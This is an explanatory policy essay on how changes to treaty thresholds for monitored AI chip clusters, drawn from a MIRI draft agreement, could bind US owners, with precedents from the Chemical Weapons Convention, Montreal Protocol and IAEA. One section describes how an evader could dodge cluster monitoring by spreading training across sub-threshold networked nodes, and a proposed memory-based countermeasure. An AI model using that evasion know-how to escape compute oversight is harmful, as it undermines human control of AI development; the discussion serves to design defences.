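# How changing treaty definitions of covered AI hardware could take effect in domestic law without new legislation

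## What a treaty definition of AI hardware looks like, and why it would change

A treaty that controls a technology has to identify what it covers, usually with a list or a set of numbers. Because technologies change, drafters often include a way to update the definition without negotiating a new treaty. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in schedules, and the Montreal Protocol, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, lists gases in annexes. A change to such a list can bind governments, but whether it also binds a company or university inside a country depends on that country's own law.

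Artificial intelligence is a plausible next case. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of factories, so people who want international limits on AI tend to propose locating and monitoring the chips. No treaty of that kind is in force. The fullest published draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

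The proposed agreement, which the United States and China would lead, aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would do so largely by limiting training, the computation that produces a model. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors can't observe these operations from outside a building, but they can find hardware. The agreement would therefore also cap how much computing power anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, which requires defining the hardware that counts toward the cap.

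### The definitions and the duty

Article II of the draft begins by defining *AI chips* as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations". The category includes graphics processors and other AI accelerators, and possibly chips designed for other purposes that could be repurposed for AI. Scher and colleagues add in brackets that an annex would have to define the term more precisely. They concede in their notes that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they mostly get around the problem by measuring computing capacity.

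The yardstick for capacity is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA. One *H100-equivalent* is 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840. TPP, a measure that American export rules also use, combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

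A chip's score is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it processes. MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip performs per second, and the 2 accounts for the two operations in each step. An H100 performs 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Including the bit length keeps the comparison fair, since a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score.

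The main duties attach to the *covered chip cluster*, which is any set of AI chips or networked cluster with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. In TPP that is 16 × 15,840 = 253,440. (The figure 15,840 turns up twice in the draft, because 16 H100s together also perform 15,840 trillion operations per second. This is an accident of having 16 chips and 16 bits.)

Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building fall outside the definition because they total exactly 16 chips, and the definition requires more than 16. A third server brings the total to 24, so the definition covers all three. Scher and colleagues list that three-server building among their examples, next to "every supercomputer".

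Article V requires each government to ensure that every covered cluster in its jurisdiction sits in a facility the government has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical organ, and that monitors can watch the chips there. Governments would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate, inventory and consolidate the clusters and hand over a register of them. Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is, with monitoring added, while the owner of a small cluster might have to ship the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider that too burdensome, since cloud customers already work this way. Smaller sets of chips could remain unmonitored as long as nobody combines them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or trains prohibited models on them.

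This duty falls on governments. A university that owns chips is not a party to the agreement, so someone has to turn the government's promise into an order that the university must obey. The 120-day period also starts only once, when the agreement enters into force, so it doesn't fit a cluster that becomes covered four years later when the threshold is lowered.

The draft leaves much of its hardware detail to annexes that have not been written, including the precise meaning of "AI chip", the full list of chip-manufacturing equipment, the definitions of "AI chip production facilities" and "relevant hardware", the production stages to be monitored, and the monitoring methods. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same hardware definitions and leaves most details to annexes,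 which a conference of all the parties would adopt and revise. It warns that many of its numbers are best guesses. A legislature that passed a law based on either text would be legislating about lists that do not yet exist.

### Why the numbers would move

The choice of 16 H100s rests partly on how long a cluster that size would take to reach the agreement's compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that an evader runs the chips on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The cluster would then reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days, and the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 730 days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls 730 days unprecedentedly long and says such a run might be detected. Price was also a factor. Sixteen H100s sold for about $500,000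 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would cross the threshold by accident.

The same 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP produces a better model every year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold annually. They conclude that, to keep the same assurance, the smallest cluster that monitors must watch would also have to shrink threefold each year. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, less than a single H100. The improvement also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

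It is uncertain how much algorithms would improve under the agreement, because it would also restrict research into them, largely to keep improvements from making the threshold outdated. If the research ban worked, a threshold might hold for years. But MIRI imagines a gap of one to two years before such an agreement takes effect, during which nothing would restrain the research, and it believes recent data show a trend much faster than threefold. The threshold could therefore already be too high when the agreement begins.

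Scher and colleagues name 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower threshold. The figure has a precedent, since a footnote to the earlier draft describes that draft's limit as twice the one the book had called clearly safe. But a lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, but Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor even clusters of 16. If engineers built tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips themselves, which Scher and colleagues think could take another two to five years, owners might not have to gather their chips into declared facilities at all.

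A different kind of revision came within five months of publication. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) described a gap in the covered-cluster definition. In distributed training, many small groups of chips, or nodes, each work on part of the data and exchange results over the internet. The definition already covered this on paper, since chips networked to perform a job together count as one cluster wherever they are, but it was hard to enforce. An evader could spread thousands of chips across nodes that were each under the limit, and if inspectors found one node, the evader could deny doing anything prohibited. The drafters had picked 25 gigabits per second because almost no home or office has a connection that fast, and because developers generally considered slower connections impractical for training.

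The researcher reviewed the literature on distributed training and built a simulator to test that assumption. The remedy was a second criterion that would also cover any cluster whose chips held more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s at 80 GB each. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many nodes. The exact factors deserve some caution because they extrapolate from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

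The memory test would cover hardware that the older definition missed. Ten chips that each match an H100 for speed but carry 150 GB of memory count as only 10 H100-equivalents, so they fall outside the regime when measured by computing capacity, but their combined 1,500 GB would bring them under the memory test. Cutting the threshold from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents changes a number, whereas adding a memory test changes what officials measure. A law that lets an official adjust the number may not authorize adding a new test.

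It isn't clear whether the memory test is a settled part of the proposal. A longer study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), followed in May and examined how feasible such evasion is and which countermeasures would help. Yet MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from the same month, gives the threshold as 16 H100-equivalents, without the memory test. So does the version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published in conference proceedings in July, which refers readers to the 2025 paper for the text of the agreement. Both versions are abridged, so the omission may mean little. Still, the draft already has two definitions of its central term, before any government has begun negotiations.

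Governments have not been eager to supply a better definition. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of frontier models, saying America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued more hopefully in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier development can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit.

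One related bill in the US Congress is S. 4456, the *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* bill (2026). According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, it would define which chips are "covered" in order to license exports to certain countries, so it would not apply to a cluster that an American university keeps at home. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on September 3, 2026, would apply to developers inside the United States, but the trade news site MeriTalk describes the systems it would ban by their abilities, such as surpassing human intelligence. MIRI counts computation and chips instead, on the grounds that nobody knows a model's abilities until somebody has trained it.

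### From a treaty to a rule that binds an owner

Suppose the United States decided to join an agreement like MIRI's. The President, or somebody acting for the President, would first sign it. For a treaty that requires ratification, *signature* signals an intention to join, and it obliges the country to do little more than avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The President would then send the text to the Senate, and two thirds of the senators present would have to vote for it. This is *Senate consent*. Newspapers often call that vote ratification, but *ratification* is the President's own later act of formally telling the other parties that the United States accepts the treaty. Once enough countries have done the same, the treaty enters into force. (Presidents also make executive agreements without the two-thirds vote. International law treats those as binding too, and the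 word "agreement" in the title of MIRI's draft leaves either route open.)

At this point the United States has obligations to China and the other parties. An American chip owner's obligations depend on whether the treaty is self-executing. Courts can apply a *self-executing* treaty directly, as they would a statute. A *non-self-executing* treaty binds the country internationally, but courts generally won't enforce it domestically until Congress has passed an *implementing statute*, an ordinary law that turns the country's promises into duties on people and companies. Article V of the draft reads like a non-self-executing provision. It obliges each government to ensure a result but leaves most of the means open, and the notes to it are based on the assumption that states will use their own legal powers, for example by requiring owners to report their clusters or by sending the police to investigate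 concealment.

Statutes rarely contain every detail, so Congress often lets a government agency issue *regulations*. These rules bind private people much as a statute does, as long as the agency stays within the power Congress gave it.

An implementing statute, or the regulations under it, must define covered AI hardware, and Congress can choose how to write the definition. A *fixed definition* sets the threshold in the statute itself, so only Congress can change it. A *dynamic reference* points to the treaty's definition as amended from time to time, so a change to the treaty's list changes the domestic rule without another vote in Congress. With *updating by regulation*, the statute authorizes a domestic official to change the legal list by rule or order.

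### A laboratory with twelve chips

A university laboratory in the United States owns 12 H100s, networked together in one room. There are no other AI chips in the building. The set cost roughly $375,000 at 2025 prices. The laboratory is a fairly ordinary owner, since MIRI compares the 16-chip threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The laboratory's cluster has a capacity of 12 × 15,840 = 190,080 TPP, which is below the threshold of 253,440. Its 960 GB of memory would also pass the 2026 test. This example assumes that the United States has ratified the treaty, that the treaty is in force, and that Congress has passed an implementing statute that bars anyone from keeping a covered cluster outside a declared facility. The laboratory has read the law, calculated that its cluster is not covered, and continued its work.

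Then the *treaty body*, the general term for an organ that can take decisions under a treaty, cuts the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, or 8 × 15,840 = 126,720 TPP. The laboratory has not bought or moved any hardware, but its cluster is now covered by the treaty and is 50% over the new limit. This raises the question of when, if ever, the laboratory must give up its room.

If Congress used a fixed definition of 16, the laboratory is still breaking no American law, although the United States may be violating the treaty for as long as the chips stay where they are. With a dynamic reference, the laboratory might become bound on the day the treaty change takes effect, possibly before anyone there has heard of it, through the decision of a body in which no member of Congress has a vote. With updating by regulation, the laboratory can carry on until an American official issues a new rule,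 which the official might issue late or decline to issue.

All these answers are based on the assumption that the cut from 16 to 8 already binds the United States as a country, but a treaty body's vote does not always have that effect.

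## How a treaty body changes a list, and when the change binds a state

Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that agree to it. Treaties with technical lists often set a different rule, because waiting for every government to ratify each new entry could take years. The procedures for changing a list fall into five groups.

| Kind of change | Who decides | Can an unwilling state stay out? | Does it bind states? |
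|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | The parties, by a vote and then by ratification in each country | Usually, by not ratifying | Yes, but normally only those that ratify |
| Simplified amendment | The parties or a treaty body, by a shorter procedure written into the treaty | Only if the treaty allows it | Yes, without fresh ratification |
| Adjustment | The parties, by a vote that changes an amount or date for something the treaty already controls | No | Yes, all parties |
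| Decision filling in a treaty term | The parties or a treaty body, where the treaty leaves them a point to settle | Rarely | It depends on how the treaty words the duty |
| Revision of a non-binding list | Members of an informal group, by consensus | Yes, and any member can block the revision | No |

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a formal and a simplified procedure for making changes. A formal amendment needs a special Amendment Conference, which meets only if at least a third of the parties support one within 30 days after the proposal is circulated. A majority of all the parties must then vote in favour, no party may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify. The amendment enters into force for all parties 30 days after the last of those states ratifies.

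Even this procedure can bind a state that never ratified the amendment. If 100 of the Convention's 193 parties voted yes and the other 93 abstained, the amendment would bind all 193 once those 100 had ratified it. But a single vote against defeats the proposal, so a government that objects can block it by attending and voting no. For the United States, ratification would ordinarily mean asking the Senate for its consent again.

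Changes to the schedules of chemicals follow a simplified procedure:

1. Any party sends the text of a change to the Director-General, who heads the Convention's secretariat and promptly passes the text to all parties and to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates all its possible consequences for the Convention and reports them to the parties and the Council.
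3. Within 90 days of receiving it, the Council recommends adoption or rejection and explains why.
4. The parties have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt or to reject.
5. If even one party objects, the Conference, in which all parties sit, decides the matter at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies everyone of the decision. An approved change enters into force for all parties 180 days later, unless the Council recommends or the Conference decides on a different period.

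An uncontested change would take about 360 days if it used all the time allowed. The first change to the schedules, which added nerve agents in 2019, took almost twenty months from proposal to entry into force, based on dates from the Government of Canada and the chemistry site Costanzi Research.

If a state objects to a proposed change, the decision moves to the Conference, which must treat it as a matter of substance. Under Article VIII of the Convention, the Conference first seeks consensus on such matters, defers the vote for 24 hours if it can't reach one, and then decides by two thirds of those present and voting. A change adopted this way also binds the states that objected or voted against it.

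That state can still withdraw from the Convention on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Because a change normally takes 180 days to enter into force, a state that acted quickly could leave before the new entry applied to it, but it would have to give up the whole treaty to avoid that entry.

### Adjusting a number in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has no objection stage. Under Article 2(9), in the text reproduced by METI, Japan's economy ministry, the parties can adjust the figures for how much each listed gas damages the ozone layer, as well as the scope, amount and timing of cuts in its production or consumption. Proposals must reach the parties six months before the meeting. The parties must try for consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide.

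Originally, that majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The London Amendment of 1990, in the text from UNEP, the United Nations environment agency, instead requires it to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. A rule like the original, but based on computing capacity, would give most of the influence to the few countries with most of the chips.

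The nearest precedent for cutting a chip threshold from 16 to 8 is a change to Article 2F of the Montreal Protocol, which caps each country's consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, gases that industry adopted as substitutes for more damaging ones. In December 1995 the parties lowered a percentage in the formula for the cap from 3.1 to 2.8, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The UN Secretary-General then gave notice, in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), that the change would enter into force for all parties on 5 August 1996, six months after the notice and eight months after the vote. No country had to ratify it.

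The parties to the Montreal Protocol can use adjustments only to change the controls on gases it already lists. To add a gas, they need a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They can do both at one meeting. According to a United Nations notice, they adopted adjustments under Article 2(9) and a separate amendment in Montreal in September 1997.

### A short procedure that went unused

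The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In an additional protocol, a state agrees to give the IAEA more information and wider access. According to the NPT Briefing Book (2026), 144 states had one in force at the end of 2025. Annex I of the model protocol, which the book reprints, lists manufacturing activities that a state must report, such as making parts for uranium centrifuges. Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export the state must report.

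Under Article 16, the Agency's 35-member Board of Governors can amend either list on the advice of a working group of experts. The amendment takes effect four months later. States don't ratify it, and they have no right to object. A state without a seat on the Board can send an expert to the working group but has no vote on the amendment.

*Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) recounts that in 1996 delegates considered requiring each state, or the General Conference of all IAEA members, to approve changes to the annexes. Opponents thought either requirement would make the process too cumbersome. Belgium proposed the working group, open to every member state, as a compromise.

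The same protocol has a stricter rule for a more important definition, "nuclear material", which determines what the Agency's main inspection system covers. Under Article 18, if the Board adds a substance to that category, the addition takes effect only when the state accepts it. The Board can therefore lengthen a list that mainly triggers reports without a state's consent, but it needs each state's consent to extend the main inspection system to new substances.

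Other provisions let the Board settle details without changing the protocol's text. Article 9 obliges a state to let inspectors sample air, water and soil over a wide area, but only after the Board has approved the method and its procedures and the Agency has consulted the state. The state accepts this duty when it joins, and the Board's later decision activates it. By contrast, under the Montreal Protocol's 1987 text, available on EUR-Lex, a limit of half the 1986 level would apply unless the parties voted otherwise. Such decisions matter internationally because the treaty makes a duty depend on them. They may have less effect in domestic law, and in 2006 an American appeals court declined to treat Montreal Protocol decisions as law it could enforce.

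Article 16 provides a fast amendment procedure, but nobody used it in its first 26 years. The negotiators took Annex II from a 1994 list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of governments of countries that export nuclear equipment. By 2023 the group had revised its list more than a dozen times, while the annex had not changed. Mayhew (2023), in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, gives the example of reactor coolant pumps. The annex refers to an engineering standard that has since been revised, so states may report too many pumps or too few.

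Goodman and Stern think the delay has become an obstacle, because governments now see a supposedly simple procedure as a significant hurdle. Mayhew worries that if the procedure goes unused for long enough, invoking it will become a political act.

In 1993 the Agency's staff proposed a voluntary reporting scheme that would use the suppliers' list "as amended from time to time", so the scheme would have updated automatically when the list changed. The Board adopted the list but insisted on approving any later amendments, and it later approved only two.

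### Lists that bind nobody

The Nuclear Suppliers Group writes its Guidelines mostly in terms of what suppliers "should" do. Under its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, for instance, a supplier should obtain assurances from a buyer "in a manner consistent with its national law and practices". The members revise the Guidelines by consensus, though they don't always have to meet. A US Commerce Department notice reprinted by Visual Compliance, a trade-compliance service, mentions a 2009 decision the group made by "silent approval" between meetings.

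Any government in the group can block a revision, and supporting one creates no treaty obligation. Each government then changes its export rules on its own schedule. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2023), the United States published a rule in August 2023 to carry out changes that the group had agreed in June 2019 and June 2022.

A non-binding list can still affect how governments read a binding treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of "especially designed or prepared" nuclear equipment without defining the phrase. Another informal group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, keeps a list of what the phrase covers. In a working paper reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the committee says its decisions contribute to interpreting the treaty, although they do not legally bind its 39 members. The committee last revised its list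 in November 2025.

These voluntary lists have kept up with technology far better than the IAEA's binding annexes. One likely reason is that governments agree more readily when they give up less. But the supplier groups are smaller than the IAEA, and their members share a commercial interest in facing the same rules as their competitors, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the lists being voluntary. A voluntary chip threshold might be easy to revise, but it would give the United States and China little assurance about each other.

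### Article III of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want a threshold that is both binding and quick to change, so their draft gives very few governments a say. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body works under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints and can recall. The technical body proposes changes to technical definitions through the Director-General, and any Council member can veto them.

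It is unclear what happens if neither Council member reacts to a proposal. In Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that the Council has to approve them. But in Article XIV it "may change specific definitions", subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that a change goes ahead unless it is vetoed. American silence would therefore block a cut from 16 to 8 if approval is necessary, but allow it if the Council only has a veto.

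The Director-General also has an emergency power to immediately change the size of covered clusters, the limits on training computation or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction poses a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so either the United States or China can end it at that point.

The draft does not define a security risk or bar the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31. It also leaves unclear whether a Council member can use its veto during the thirty days. Article III gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for emergencies, but it provides that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days". If the thirty days are guaranteed, an emergency change could bind even the United States against its will for that period.

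If the Director-General used this power to cut the threshold to 8, the university laboratory's 12 H100s would become a covered cluster under the agreement that day, without the four-to-six-month delay in the older treaties. But the change would last only 30 days, while governments initially get 120 days to move their clusters. If the United States ordered the laboratory to ship its chips away, the threshold could return to 16 before they arrived.

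Countries outside the Council have much less protection. Japan or France, for example, would have no vote or veto unless the Council admitted them. Under Article XIV, the Council can even amend the agreement's articles by consensus. It must circulate its proposal and reasons to the other parties, which can make recommendations, but no other party needs to ratify the amendment.

Leaving the treaty is also harder than leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention. A party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. It could not leave before a new threshold applied to it.

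Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most responsive when few parties must approve changes. They expect the consensus rule to protect the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. But the same rule lets one government prevent a threshold from being tightened for more than thirty days. The drafters leave the Council's membership to negotiation, and each powerful country that demanded a seat would add another veto.

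### Is a lower threshold a technical change?

Lowering the threshold can reasonably be called a technical correction. If better algorithms have made 16 H100-equivalents too high, a lower figure only restores the protection that governments originally agreed to. But the cut also imposes duties on owners who had none and gives governments more clusters to find. If repeated cuts took the threshold below a single H100, an agreement about data centres would have become one about individual chips, which would be hard to call a technical correction even though each cut changed only one number.

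The older treaties offer different ways to decide which provisions can be changed by a simplified procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention generally allows simplified changes to its annexes only on "matters of an administrative or technical nature". But every change to its list of chemicals goes through the simplified procedure, so nobody has to prove that a new entry is merely technical. The procedure cannot be used for some other provisions, including definitions that relate only to challenge inspections.

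Under the Montreal Protocol, a change counts as an adjustment if the treaty already controls the substance. Cutting the capacity limit to 8 would therefore be an adjustment, because the MIRI draft already regulates clusters by computing capacity. The memory test that MIRI suggested in 2026 is more like adding a new substance, since it would cover hardware that the capacity limit leaves out. If negotiators followed the IAEA's stricter rule for nuclear material, even the cut to 8 would need each state's acceptance, because a covered cluster is subject to inspection and possibly relocation.

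The MIRI draft is less clear about which changes require an amendment. Article XIV requires one for "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of certain articles, and cutting the cluster-size threshold from 16 to 8 probably isn't such a revision. But it also describes amendments as revisions to the main body of the agreement, which includes the number 16 in Article II. Article III removes most of the doubt about the number by listing cluster size among the things the Director-General can change in an emergency, but it does not mention memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that negotiators could add the Chemical Weapons Convention's distinction between amendments and technical changes.

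A state that loses a vote under any of these binding procedures consented to the procedure when it joined, and international law treats that as enough. But that consent is weak when the procedure has few limits, because a government that ratified a threshold of 16 may never have considered whether it would accept 2. The United States would have a veto under the MIRI draft, but the official who cast it would presumably answer to the President. Article III gives no role to the Senate, which would have consented to the original number, or to the House of Representatives, which would have had no vote on the treaty.

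## Definitions fixed in the statute: the Chemical Weapons Convention in US law

If Congress writes a treaty's threshold into the implementing statute, both chambers have to pass a new bill to change it. That is the main political argument for a fixed definition, because members can demand a recorded vote and voters know whom to blame. Owners also get certainty, which matters when a mistake could mean prison. A laboratory can read the statute, count its chips and know whether the statute covers it. By setting the number itself, Congress also avoids a constitutional dispute under the *nondelegation doctrine*, which bars it from giving its legislative power to others.

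Fixing the definitions in the statute creates a gap whenever the treaty changes and Congress doesn't amend the law. Until a new bill passes, the United States has an obligation to the other parties that American law doesn't require anyone to meet. Under the MIRI draft, the United States could veto a change, so the gap would mostly be between what the President had accepted and what Congress had enacted. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, other countries can outvote the United States, so American law could lag behind changes to the list that no branch of the American government wanted.

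Congress copied the Convention's schedules into a statute in 1998. The parties to the Convention changed the schedules in 2019, and American companies became subject to the new entries even though Congress never updated its copy. Whether a fixed definition stops a treaty change from taking effect in US law seems to depend on where in the statute Congress puts it.

### Three ways to define a chemical

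The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* implemented the treaty by imposing duties on Americans. Its definitions, now in section 6701 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, identify chemicals in three ways.

Paragraphs (10) to (12) define "Schedule 1 chemical agent", "Schedule 2 chemical agent" and "Schedule 3 chemical agent" by listing 12, 14 and 17 entries respectively, some of which cover whole families of compounds. Schedule 1 contains substances with little use except as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, while the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 have more industrial uses. Only Congress can change the lists, even to correct a spelling error such as "clorovinyl" for "chlorovinyl" in an entry for lewisite, a blister agent. The Code records no amendment to the section since 1998.

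Other paragraphs of the same section refer to the treaty. Paragraphs (7) and (13) cite the "schedules contained in the Annex on Chemicals" for the toxic chemicals and precursors that the Convention's inspection system covers. Paragraph (15) defines an "unscheduled discrete organic chemical" as a carbon compound, with a few exceptions, that is not on any of those schedules. Congress did not add "as amended from time to time", so these references could mean either the annex as it stood in 1998 or the annex as it stands today.

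The third method defines chemicals by their effects, without a list. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can kill people or animals, temporarily disable them or permanently injure them by interfering with life processes. A newly invented nerve agent is therefore a toxic chemical under US law, even if no government knows it exists.

### The Novichok additions

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. On 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Convention. Russia responded in December with proposals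 that included three more families.

After a party objected to Russia's original proposals, Russia consulted the other three governments and submitted a modified version, according to the parallel decision by the OPCW (2019). The Conference approved both sets of changes on 27 November 2019, by consensus according to the Associated Press (2019).

The changes entered into force on 7 June 2020. The OPCW's staff had given governments some warning of what this would involve in January, when they issued *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Congress did not change the statutory list, and the US Commerce Department did not add the chemicals to its own regulations until 7 January 2021, in *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

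Once a chemical is listed in Schedule 1, private firms may produce it only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, according to *Impact of Proposed Additions to the "Annex on Chemicals"* (2019), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers these rules. A facility that makes more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals in a year must file declarations, obtain government approval and accept international inspections. Anyone planning a new facility of that kind must notify the government 200 days in advance.

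For seven months, the treaty covered chemicals that the American regulations did not list. This probably did little harm, because hardly anyone makes Novichoks commercially. The same delay would matter more for chips. If the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents should fall to about 8.4 in seven months.

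Commerce stated in the 2021 rule that it had no discretion over the additions, and it skipped the usual public comment period on the ground that the rule concerned foreign affairs. It couldn't choose which chemicals the treaty listed, but it evidently had some control over when American companies would have to comply. Its power to regulate those companies had to come from Congress, because the treaty could not by itself give that power to a federal agency.

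### What the Senate asked for in 1997

The U.S. Senate (1997) had anticipated changes to the schedules when it consented to the Convention. It attached 28 conditions, and Condition 23 deals with additions to the Annex on Chemicals. Once the Convention's Director-General circulates a proposed addition, the President has 10 days to notify the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. A report must follow within 60 days of the circulation, or within 30 days of a favourable recommendation by the Executive Council if that comes sooner. The report must assess:

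- the likely effect on American industry;
- the costs and benefits for national security;
- the effect on American obligations under the Convention's inspection rules.

The President must also consult the Senate, before the Council acts, on whether the United States should object.

Condition 23 gives senators information about changes to the schedules and a chance to object, but no vote. The House has no role under this condition. Condition 6 requires the President to submit any formal amendment to the Senate as a treaty, so the Senate kept its veto over changes to the body of the Convention.

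The Novichok proposals tested the arrangement. President Trump delegated the reporting duty to the Secretary of State on 5 November 2018. The OPCW document containing the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal is dated 25 October 2018, so if the Director-General circulated it that day, the report was due by 24 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish its inquiry into the effect on industry until 14 August 2019, almost eight months later. The State Department may have sent the Senate a report on time based on what it already knew, but that report could not have drawn on the public inquiry.

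The bureau asked companies whether the new listings would significantly harm their legitimate business, and gave them until 13 September to reply with figures. Nobody commented, so the Novichok episode is a weak test of how the system handles a dispute. A proposal to halve a chip threshold would affect universities, start-ups and cloud companies, and at least some of them would presumably comment.

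### Where the frozen lists matter

Commerce could regulate Novichoks without a new statute because most of the Act's commands don't use the frozen terms.

| Provision | How Congress described its scope | Does it reach a newly listed Novichok? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban (18 U.S.C. 229) | "Chemical weapon", which depends on the definition of a toxic chemical by effect | Yes, and it did before the listing |
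| Records and reports (22 U.S.C. 6741) | A substance "subject to the Convention" | Yes, if this means the current Convention, but only through a regulation |
| Inspections (22 U.S.C. 6723) | A place "subject to inspection pursuant to the Convention" | Yes, on the same reading |
| Warrants for routine inspections (22 U.S.C. 6725) | Partly "Schedule 1 chemical agents" and the matching terms for Schedules 2 and 3 | Doubtful in part |

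Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly possess or use a chemical weapon, punishable by any term of years in prison, and the offender can face the death penalty if the crime kills someone. Using a Novichok as a weapon has been a federal crime since 1998, before any schedule listed it. The later listing affected people with a lawful reason to make it, who became subject to the rules for declarations and inspections.

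For reporting, the U.S. Code requires the State Department, which coordinates American compliance, to ensure that regulations cover everyone who makes, uses or trades a substance "subject to the Convention". This phrase appears to be a dynamic reference, since it covers more substances as the treaty list grows, but the requirement applies to the government, and companies don't have to file reports until an agency issues the regulation. In practice, Congress combined a reference to the treaty with updating by regulation, and a fixed list in the same Act has little effect.

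The fixed list matters mainly in the warrant provision. If an owner refuses to let international inspectors in, the government needs an administrative warrant from a judge. Under section 6725 of the U.S. Code, the government's affidavit must show that the inspection serves one of several purposes. For a private facility "related to Schedule 1 chemical agents", the purpose is to check that the site isn't secretly making such agents and that it has declared its quantities correctly.

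Suppose a pharmaceutical laboratory makes a Novichok for medical research and nothing else on the schedules. The chemical is on the treaty's Schedule 1 but not on the statute's, so the laboratory's lawyer could argue that the facility isn't related to a "Schedule 1 chemical agent" and that this clause doesn't authorize a warrant. The government could fall back on another clause, which covers facilities for Schedule 3 agents and "any other chemical production facility". But that clause only allows inspectors to check that activities match the site's declarations, a narrower purpose than looking for undeclared production.

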